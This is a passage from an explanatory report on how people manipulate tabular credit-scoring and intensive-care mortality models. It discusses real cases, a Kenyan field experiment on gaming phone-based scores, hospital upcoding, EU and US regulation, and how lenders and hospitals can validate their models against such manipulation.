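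An applicant who fools the model also isn't guaranteed a loan. American Banker's *Biggest online lenders don't always check key borrower details* describes how Prosper, another online lender, calculates an offer from the applicant's stated income and a credit report, and runs its verification checks later, often after listing the loan for investors. An LCLD attack counts as successful at the first stage, before these checks.

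The verification field could make the LCLD tests more realistic. A tester could let the attack change income freely only in records marked "not verified", and add the cost of forging documents for the others. Even then, some of the original incomes in LCLD are probably already false, and none of these led to a refusal because Lending Club approved every loan in the data.

### Altered dates inside Lending Club

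The best-documented change to Lending Club's records came from inside the company. In March and April 2016, it sold $22 million of loans to one investor against the investor's instructions, as Lending Club (2016) disclosed when it announced Laplanche's resignation. Someone had changed the application date for $3.0 million of these loans in a live database so that they would appear to meet the investor's requirement, according to the company's account in Business Insider's *LendingClub, the US posterchild of online lending, is in a life-threatening crisis*. On its earnings call, LendingClub (2016) attributed the change to senior management.

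Euromoney's *Securitization U-turn behind catastrophe at Lending Club* counts 361 altered loans, or about $8,300 each, and reports that the company dealt with the dates within 48 hours of detecting the change. The loans were ineligible because of the wording of the power of attorney in their documents. Presumably newer applications had the right wording, so a later date made an old loan look acceptable.

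Nobody changed the application dates to fool a credit model. The borrowers already had their loans, and the investor's objection had nothing to do with credit quality or price. The case matters for LCLD because an employee with database access can change any field, including the application date and the fields that Lending Club controls. A test of dishonest applicants would rightly hold the date fixed, because borrowers can't edit it.

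Future Nexus reports that an outside firm reviewed the other loans from the first quarter of 2016 and found no further changes to the data. This suggests that employees did not alter those loans, but a search for altered records would not detect an applicant who invented her income, because the stored record would match what she typed.

### An experiment that paid people to game a score

Loan files show the result of manipulation but rarely its cost. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) ran a field experiment to measure the cost directly, reported in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Many Kenyan lenders score applicants by how they use their phones, and the researchers built an app that collected over 1,000 similar measures, including calls, texts and battery use. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid small weekly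 rewards by mobile money instead. A Kenyan shilling was worth about one US cent.

The experiment had three kinds of week:

1. In control weeks, the reward didn't depend on how participants used their phones. This showed each person's natural behaviour.
2. In simple weeks, the app paid for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. The researchers chose the behaviour and the rate at random, and some rates were negative.
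3. In complex weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. Some saw the formula and a calculator for trying out different behaviour. Others saw only the goal.

The simple weeks reveal the costs. Suppose a person naturally sends *x*<sub>0</sub> texts a week, and moving to *x* costs ½*c*(*x* − *x*<sub>0</sub>)², so that each additional text is more bother than the one before. If the app pays *β* per text, the person does best by choosing

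*x* = *x*<sub>0</sub> + *β*/*c*

The researchers set *β* and observe the change in behaviour, so they can solve for *c*. The table uses costs from the online appendix to their study (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026). The last column applies the formula to a payment of one cent per unit.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost *c* | Predicted weekly change |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 more |
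| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 more |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 1 more |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | almost none |
| Average call length, in seconds | 3.1 million | none |

As expected, behaviour that depends on other people is harder to change. But the very large figure for call length is not a reliable measure of how hard it is to change. The estimation method assumes that a behaviour is hard to change unless the data clearly show otherwise, so a noisy measure can look almost impossible to manipulate.

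The researchers also asked 171 people to predict these responses. Their predictions implied a cost of 3.8 for sending a text and 5.4 for making a call, about 100 times and 11 times the measured costs. Robustness tests that rely on guessed costs, such as the price of a fake diploma in the Home Credit experiments, may be similarly inaccurate.

### How the adjusted scoring rule performed

A standard scoring rule chooses its weights *β* to fit people's natural behaviour. The researchers' adjusted rule allows for the response to those weights:

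min<sub>*α*,*β*</sub> E[(*y* − *α* − *β*(*x*<sub>0</sub> + *β*/*c*))²]

Here *y* is the payment the person should get, given their true income or other characteristic, and *α* is a constant. A large weight on an easily changed behaviour now counts against the rule, because it gives people a reason to change it.

In Nairobi, people with high incomes sent fewer texts, so the standard income rule deducted 0.395 cents for every text sent. According to the formula, this should lead the average participant to send about 11 fewer texts a week. The adjusted rule cut the deduction to 0.107 cents, which lowers the predicted reduction to about three texts a week. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts and kept most of the weight on outgoing calls.

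The researchers measured how far actual payments were from the correct ones. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) across all the characteristics they tried to predict.

| Rule | Formula kept secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The adjusted rule, when disclosed, had an error 9.3% above that of the secret standard rule. The difference between the two disclosed rules was statistically significant for all characteristics together (p = 0.021), but not for income alone (p = 0.495).

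The reported size of the effect changed between versions of the paper, from 23% and 8% in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) to 17% and 6% in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023). The adjusted rule performed better in both versions, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

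When participants saw the formula, about 75% of the measured changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction, compared with about 39% when they saw only the goal. For instance, people told to act like high earners tended to send more texts, which lowered their reward. This supports the suspicion that a refused applicant with no access to the model would do much worse than the attacks on LCLD.

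Keeping a scoring model secret doesn't stop a determined fraudster. Björkegren and colleagues quote a 2015 Bloomberg report of a man who spent several months studying a phone lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, worked out its scoring and took $30,000 in one day. This was a real-world black-box attack, and it needed only 30 phone identities, while the search stage of the LCLD attack can try roughly 10,000 rows per record. He also had no reason to stay close to an existing customer's record, since he could build the phone histories from scratch.

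The experiment did not test how people would behave with a real loan at stake. Its rewards were about the size of a typical Kenyan digital loan, but nobody had to repay them. The data also predicted income very weakly, explaining under 3% of the variation, so the rules had little accuracy to lose. The researchers also helped participants when they joined by discussing how to change each type of behaviour.

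### Lying, gaming and real improvement

An applicant can get a better score without becoming a better risk, and she can do it without telling a lie.

| Change | Is the record true? | Does the risk fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Stating an income of $53,000 when it is $48,000 | No | No |
| Making extra calls because the score rewards them | Yes | No |
| Paying off a card and keeping the balance low | Yes | Probably |

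Checking documents can catch the false income but not the extra calls, because those really happened. To counter the calls, a lender has to give less weight to behaviour that is easy to change. It should not use either measure against someone who pays off the card, since it wants borrowers to do that.

Removing every manipulable feature is a cruder solution, and in the Kenyan simulations it sometimes discarded useful information. Retraining the model after each round of gaming worked about as well as the adjusted rule after four rounds, but then got worse because each new model accounted only for behaviour in the previous round.

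The Kenyan experiment's design all but ensured that it measured gaming, because each participant's income came from a survey at enrolment and a week of extra phone calls wouldn't raise it. The researchers' model leaves out behaviour that changes the outcome itself. Outside the experiment, gaming is harder to distinguish from such behaviour. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people named qualifying for a larger digital loan as one of their top five reasons for keeping savings in mobile accounts. Savings that stay there can help repay the loan, unlike money borrowed from a relative for a week.

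A lender could distinguish real improvement from manipulation by encouraging a random group of borrowers to make a change, such as building up savings, and comparing their later repayments with everybody else's. LCLD can't support this test because it records each borrower only once, and robust accuracy measured on it counts real improvement as a successful attack.

### What hospitals change

Hospitals have financial reasons to alter records. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson et al., 2019) argues that medicine is a likely target for attacks because so much money depends on recorded diagnoses and some providers already adjust their claims to suit insurers' rules. If an insurer replaces those rules with a model, the same providers have a reason to look for claims the model will approve. This argument is based on incentives rather than an observed attack.

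Upcoding, the practice it builds on, is well documented. Silverman and Skinner (2004), in *Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership*, tracked how American hospitals classified patients with pneumonia and other respiratory infections. Between 1989 and 1996, the share in the highest-paying category rose by 10 percentage points at non-profit hospitals, 23 points at for-profit ones and 37 points at those that converted to for-profit ownership. Sicker patients or more careful record-keeping could explain part of the rise, but neither seems likely to explain why it differed so much by ownership.

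Hospitals can upcode measurements as well as diagnoses. After German hospitals began to receive more money for babies below certain birth weights, too many recorded weights fell just under the limits. Jürges and Köberlein (2015), in *What Explains DRG Upcoding in Neonatology?*, estimate that hospitals moved at least 12,000 premature babies into a lower weight class and gained more than €100 million. As in Garmaise's mortgage data, the pattern shows that manipulation happened but doesn't identify the false records.

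In both cases, hospitals made patients look sicker, which is the reverse of the WIDS attacks. Hospitals could still gain from exaggerating illness if officials judge them by the ratio of actual deaths to the number predicted by a mortality model. Suppose a unit has 1,000 patients, 90 deaths and 90 predicted deaths, so its ratio is 1. If staff record more severe illness and the average predicted risk rises from 9% to 10%, the ratio falls to 0.9, and the unit appears to have 10% fewer deaths than expected. This can happen without any patient's predicted risk crossing an alarm threshold, so robust accuracy on WIDS wouldn't detect it.

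A hospital can also improve its rating without falsifying records, by avoiding patients who are likely to do badly. Björkegren and colleagues cite work by Dranove and colleagues on report cards for health providers as an example of gaming. Constraints on individual records can't detect that a hospital is avoiding patients, because the records it does have are all true.

There appears to be no confirmed public case of anybody attacking an ICU mortality model in use.

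### Comparison with the features the attacks change

| What people changed | Who changed it | Treatment in LCLD or WIDS |
|---|---|---|
| Stated income | Applicants | Probably mutable in LCLD, with no cost for proof |
| Stated assets | Applicants | No equivalent among the LCLD features described |
| Phone use | Paid volunteers, a fraudster | Not in LCLD |
| Application date | Lending Club's senior management | Outside an applicant's control |
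| Diagnosis or birth weight | Hospitals | WIDS attacks test the opposite error, towards survival |

Income is the clearest overlap between what borrowers misreport in practice and what the LCLD attacks change. The attacks can also change credit-history features that applicants would struggle to alter, such as the number of past bankruptcies, if that feature is mutable. It would be useful to add a much weaker attack that changes only income and loan purpose, uses round figures, and requires no knowledge of the model. If that attack reversed many decisions, a lender would have more reason to worry than if only CAA succeeded.

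The evidence on billing gives little indication of which vital signs or laboratory results in WIDS someone would falsify. Ordinary recording errors are still the better reason to test the model against changes in these values.

### Why missing reports prove little

A lender usually learns that something is wrong when a borrower stops paying, but most defaults have ordinary causes such as illness or a lost job. If a borrower lies and then repays, nobody has a reason to investigate. Counts of application fraud therefore include only detected cases. Similarly, when a very sick patient dies in a hospital, the death looks like the result of the illness even if a false reading delayed an alarm.

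Companies also have little reason to publish the attacks they find, since publication could embarrass them and teach others the method. Lending Club disclosed the altered dates while explaining its chief executive's departure to shareholders. The bank in Luxembourg said some users were trying to game its systems, but its features and rules are confidential, so outsiders can't tell what those users changed.

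If a lender thoroughly checks 300 randomly chosen loans and finds no false statements, it can rule out widespread lying but not a small group of skilled fraudsters. A 10% rate of false applications would almost certainly have shown up. The true rate could still be as high as 1%, because about one audit in 20 would find nothing at that rate. On 100,000 loans, that would be 1,000 false applications.

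## What validation and law require of systems in use

Detected fraud and errors are a poor guide to what a model will face, so lenders and hospitals have to test it before anything goes wrong. From late 2027, a European Union law will require many of these models to resist adversarial examples. American rules are less direct. Lenders must explain refusals, and some clinical software needs clearance as a medical device, but the banking regulators' guidance on models doesn't mention adversarial inputs.

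### The EU AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including triaging emergency patients and assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud. Annex I covers products that need an outside safety assessment under EU product law, such as many medical devices.

A model like those trained on LCLD would fall under Annex III if a lender used it to decide on applications. The Luxembourg bank's overdraft forest probably would too, while Feedzai's card-fraud classifier would probably be exempt. The status of intensive-care models is less clear. A WIDS record describes a patient's whole first day in the unit, which is too late for emergency triage. If doctors used the prediction to guide treatment, the model would probably be medical-device software, and EU device law generally requires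 an outside assessment for such software. If the hospital used the model only to compare its death rate with the expected rate, it might not be high-risk.

In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk duties to two new dates through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists credit scoring under the earlier date, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists medical devices under the later one.

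| Route | Examples | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | Credit scoring, emergency patient triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products | Medical-device software | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponed duties are those in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

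A system already on the market before its compliance date generally comes under these duties only if its design later changes significantly. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. It is unclear whether adversarial retraining counts as a significant change. If it does, a lender has a reason not to retrain a fragile old model, because retraining would bring the model under these duties.

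Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Its fourth paragraph requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. A mistyped blood pressure is one such error. The fifth paragraph covers "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to change its output. Developers must take measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act also calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

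An applicant who overstates her income fits the fifth paragraph awkwardly, because the lender invited her to fill in the form and she is lying about a fact rather than exploiting a flaw in the software. Someone who tries thousands of applications on a copy of the model fits it much better. A cautious lender would test for both, since either can produce the same row of data.

Article 15 does not specify a minimum robust accuracy, a perturbation budget or an attack to test against. FEDIL reports that the EU moved the deadlines partly so that technical standards would be ready before enforcement. The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, so it does not cover XGBoost. No published standard appears to set a robustness requirement specifically for tabular models.

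### American guidance on bank models

In April 2026, three American banking regulators replaced the model-risk guidance that banks had used since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

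The guidance covers statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to an ordinary credit-scoring network or a set of boosted trees. It excludes deterministic rules, so a filter that rejects impossible loans does not count as a "model", even though the safety of the credit-scoring model may depend on it.

Validation under the guidance has three parts. The bank examines the model's design and assumptions, compares its predictions with actual outcomes, and monitors it in use. An evasion test would fit into the first part. Comparing predictions with outcomes is unlikely to reveal an attack, because a borrower who invented an income and then defaulted looks like any other borrower the model misjudged.

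According to its *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models. The regulators planned to ask banks about their use of AI, so more specific guidance may follow.

### Explaining a refusal

American lenders must also comply with Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A refused applicant is entitled to specific reasons, and a failing score isn't a sufficient reason by itself, as America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains. Under the official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must come from factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. (The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.)

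One accepted method compares the applicant, factor by factor, with people who narrowly passed. Ana, the invented applicant with one missed payment, an $8,000 card balance and $4,000 in savings, had a risk score of 54, and the lender refused anyone at 50 or above. Suppose people who narrowly pass average 0.6 missed payments, a $7,000 balance and $3,000 in savings, which gives a score of 49. Compared with that average, missed payments add 4 points to Ana's score, her card balance adds 2, and her savings subtract 1. The lender would give missed payments and card balance as its reasons for refusing her.

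Ana now knows which factors to work on, or to lie about if the lender doesn't check them. The lender doesn't have to explain how each factor counted against her. European law may require more. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people are entitled to an explanation of how an automated credit assessment used their data. The court suggested that a lender could do this by showing how different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is very close to an adversarial example, which is another reason not to rely on secrecy for protection.

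The duty to explain refusals also counts against one defence. The Luxembourg group made attacks harder by adding features that equal 1 when exactly one of two values is above average. If such a feature were a principal reason for a refusal, an American lender would have to disclose it, even if its connection with repayment was unclear. The lender might have to tell an applicant that exactly one of her income and loan amount was above average, which would give her little to act on.

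Lenders must still give specific reasons for refusing credit, although the CFPB has withdrawn some of its guidance on this duty. Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), lenders may not use algorithms that are too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). The bureau withdrew this circular and 66 other documents in May 2025, without disputing their conclusions. It also amended Regulation B with effect from July 2026, but the summary of that rule, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, lists discrimination, discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, not refusal notices. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a new circular from May 2026. Lenders should look for an official copy before citing it,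 but Regulation B applies whether or not they find one.

### Clinical software in the United States

Congress exempted some clinical decision support from device regulation in 2016. One condition is that the software doesn't analyse medical images or certain signals, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out. Another is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation, so that they needn't rely mainly on the software. That basis is difficult to review when a network combines 186 features into one probability.

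The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The agency will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Time-critical use can still bring software under FDA oversight, as JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* points out. A bedside alarm that uses live monitor data is therefore more likely to need clearance than a score a doctor consults the next morning, though this depends on the product's intended use.

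If the software counts as a medical device and can connect to the internet, its maker must give the FDA a list of its software components and a plan for finding and fixing security flaws. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also lists model evasion as a threat. Neither the requirement nor the draft specifies how many wrong readings a hospital's model should tolerate.

### A lender's validation

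Suppose a lender wants to use a new model to approve or refuse personal loans. It first identifies who can alter each field. One list of mutable features isn't enough, because an applicant, an employee and the lender's own software can make very different changes.

| Field | Who or what can change it | Treatment in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Stated income | Applicant | Free if unchecked; otherwise add the cost of forged documents |
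| Loan amount and purpose | Applicant | Free to change |
| Open accounts | Applicant, by opening or closing accounts | Allow changes possible before the next credit report |
| Past bankruptcies | Applicant, by going bankrupt again | May rise but not fall |
| Interest rate and instalment | Lender's pricing software | Recalculate after every change |
| Any stored field | Employee with database access | Test separately, along with access controls |

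Next, the lender writes the constraints and checks its past applications against them. Suppose 600 of 200,000 applications break the instalment rule. If nearly all are off by less than a cent, the rule needs a tolerance for rounding. If they all belong to one loan product, the formula may be missing a fee. The lender should also copy some valid records, break one rule in each and confirm that the filter rejects them. Loan officers can then review altered records that passed the filter to find missing rules.

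Unlike the researchers who built LCLD, the lender can run altered applications through its own software, which updates the interest rate when the stated income changes.

The tester then attacks the model at several budgets, starting from the records of refused applicants as well as those of borrowers who defaulted. Budgets in dollars are easier to interpret than L2 distances. Any attack that succeeds at $100 also counts at $1,000. For boosted trees, the tester should also try adversarial records built to fool a neural network, because direct attacks on tree models can miss many weaknesses.

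The table shows invented results for 10,000 loans, of which 2,000 default. "Attacked" is the share of defaults still flagged when every defaulter attacks.

| Model | Loans flagged | Defaults flagged | Good loans flagged | Attacked, $100 | Attacked, $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4,000 | 65% | 34% | 45% | 35% |
| Adversarially trained | 5,000 | 75% | 44% | 65% | 60% |
| Same model, higher cut-off | 4,000 | 63% | 34% | 54% | 49% |

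At $100, adversarial training raises recall under attack by 9 points when both models flag 4,000 loans. Without matching the number of flagged loans, the gain appears to be 20 points, but the adversarially trained model also refuses 800 more good borrowers. The 9-point gain may still be worth having, and the lender can weigh it against a 2-point loss of recall when nobody attacks.

The model must also respond when a borrower really becomes riskier. The tester can run the missed-payment test on each file, then check whether scores changed in time for real customers whose finances got worse.

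Finally, the lender decides which cases a person reviews. The Luxembourg bank's staff reviewed only refusals, so a successful attack escaped review. A better queue would include approvals that depend on an unchecked figure, records that break a constraint and a random sample of everything else. If an American loan officer refuses somebody the model had approved, the stated reasons must come from the officer's review, not from the score. If a record is merely inconsistent, the lender can ask for the missing or corrected information, whereas TabularBench's rule would refuse the application.

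### A hospital's validation

For an intensive-care model, the ways a field can be altered are mostly faults. A monitor sends heart rate automatically and may lose contact with the patient. A nurse types in the coma score, the laboratory measures creatinine, and software fills in missing values. The hospital should record the source and time of every value, because a normal result measured this morning and a normal value assumed by the software should not be trusted equally.

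The constraints include keeping each minimum at or below its maximum and each value within plausible limits for its unit. A glucose of 110 mg/dL is 6.1 mmol/L, for example, so a feed that changes units without warning would make a healthy patient appear to have almost no blood sugar. Clinicians should review real records that break a rule before anyone uses that rule as a filter, because a reading that looks impossible may come from a patient close to death rather than a faulty blood pressure cuff.

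The hospital can set budgets by the number of wrong readings (one, two, then five) instead of in dollars. Each reading may change by no more than the error the hospital has found in its own repeat measurements of that type. The tester alters the raw readings, reruns the data preparation and compares three cases: random errors at the measured rate, late results and the constrained attack.

Suppose the model is tested on 1,000 patients, of whom 90 die, and it flags 68 of the deaths and 170 survivors. These numbers are roughly TabTransformer's on WIDS, but the rest of the example is invented. With random errors, the model flags 67 deaths and 173 survivors. With laboratory results six hours late, it flags 61 deaths and 150 survivors. The attack, which puts the worst single error in every record, causes the largest drop, to 52 deaths. But if late results are common, they would cause the model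 to miss more deaths in practice, and the hospital would do better to speed up its laboratory than to retrain the model.

The hospital can test whether the model responds to deterioration by replaying the records of patients who got worse. Real records avoid the unlikely combinations of values found in artificial test cases. Suppose the predicted risk rose for 180 of 200 such patients, stayed flat for 12 and fell for eight. A clinician should look at those eight first. The hospital also needs to replay the records of patients who stayed stable, since a model that raises every patient's predicted risk overnight would pass the first test.

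Daily minima and maxima also cause a problem if staff update the model's inputs during the day, because the lowest blood pressure so far can only fall and the highest can only rise. Doctors can see a patient's decline in these values but cannot easily see a recovery, so the model probably needs the latest reading too.

Staff should see the values behind each alarm and how old those values are. A low score shouldn't cancel routine checks or override a nurse's concern. When a reading breaks a constraint, the software should prompt staff to repeat the measurement and keep any existing alarm active, because the patient may be in danger even if the reading is wrong.

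### How far benchmark results can help

A lender can use LCLD to check its testing software before attacking its own model. CAA left undefended RLN with a robust accuracy of 0.0% at a budget of 0.5. If the lender's copy of the attack leaves a similar RLN at 60%, the installation is faulty. The benchmark also provides good evidence that attacks must respect the constraints and that adversarial training can produce a model that flags everybody or nobody. Both findings belong in a validation file because they affect how the lender tests.

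STG's 53.6% robust accuracy on LCLD is not a pass mark for another lender's model, which has different applicants, features and cut-offs, and whose applicants may control different fields. A model could reach 60% because the tester wrongly treated stated income as fixed, or 40% because the attack erased bankruptcies, which no applicant can do. The same applies to WIDS, since one hospital may type readings by hand and another may collect them automatically. A robust accuracy figure is useful in the file only alongside the attack budget, the constraints, the list of changeable fields and the number of false alarms.

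### Checking inputs or hardening the model

Lenders have the strongest case for spending on verification before hardening their models. Even a perfectly robust model has to score a higher income favorably, so it can't distinguish a real pay rise from a false claim. A lender can do so by checking a payslip. Verification also protects every model the lender will use later, whereas adversarial training has to be repeated for each new one. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* already includes "Unable to verify income" among its sample reasons for refusing credit.

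Verifying incomes can cost little. Suppose a check costs $15 and catches 70% of false incomes, and the lender loses an average of $6,000 on each loan obtained with a false income. Checking every applicant pays for itself if more than one application in 280 would otherwise lead to such a loan (15 ÷ (0.7 × 6,000) = 0.36%).

The lender can spend less by using the model to choose whose income to verify. The lender rescores each approved application with the income reduced by a fifth and asks for proof only if the decision changes. If it changes for a quarter of applications, the average cost falls to $3.75. An applicant who claims twice her real income may escape this check, so the lender should also verify unusually high incomes and a random sample of applications.

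The main objection to verifying inputs is that some decisions can't wait for it. An American lender generally has 30 days to decide once an application is complete, which is enough time to check a payslip, but the Luxembourg bank has to decide on an overdraft while the customer is paying. In intensive care, a repeat blood test may take longer than the patient can safely wait. Other inputs can't be verified at all. Nobody can prove what an applicant will do with the money, and phone records may be accurate even though the applicant made extra calls just to improve her score. Strict checks also turn away honest people with irregular work and few documents.

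For these inputs, the lender has to limit how much the model relies on them, harden the model, or hold back part of the loan until the checks are done. Removing every changeable field usually weakens the model too much, as the Home Credit results showed. A lender that doesn't yet check incomes should probably start by checking them, and harden the model against whatever remains. A hospital should respond to the alarm first, then repeat the measurement while somebody is with the patient.
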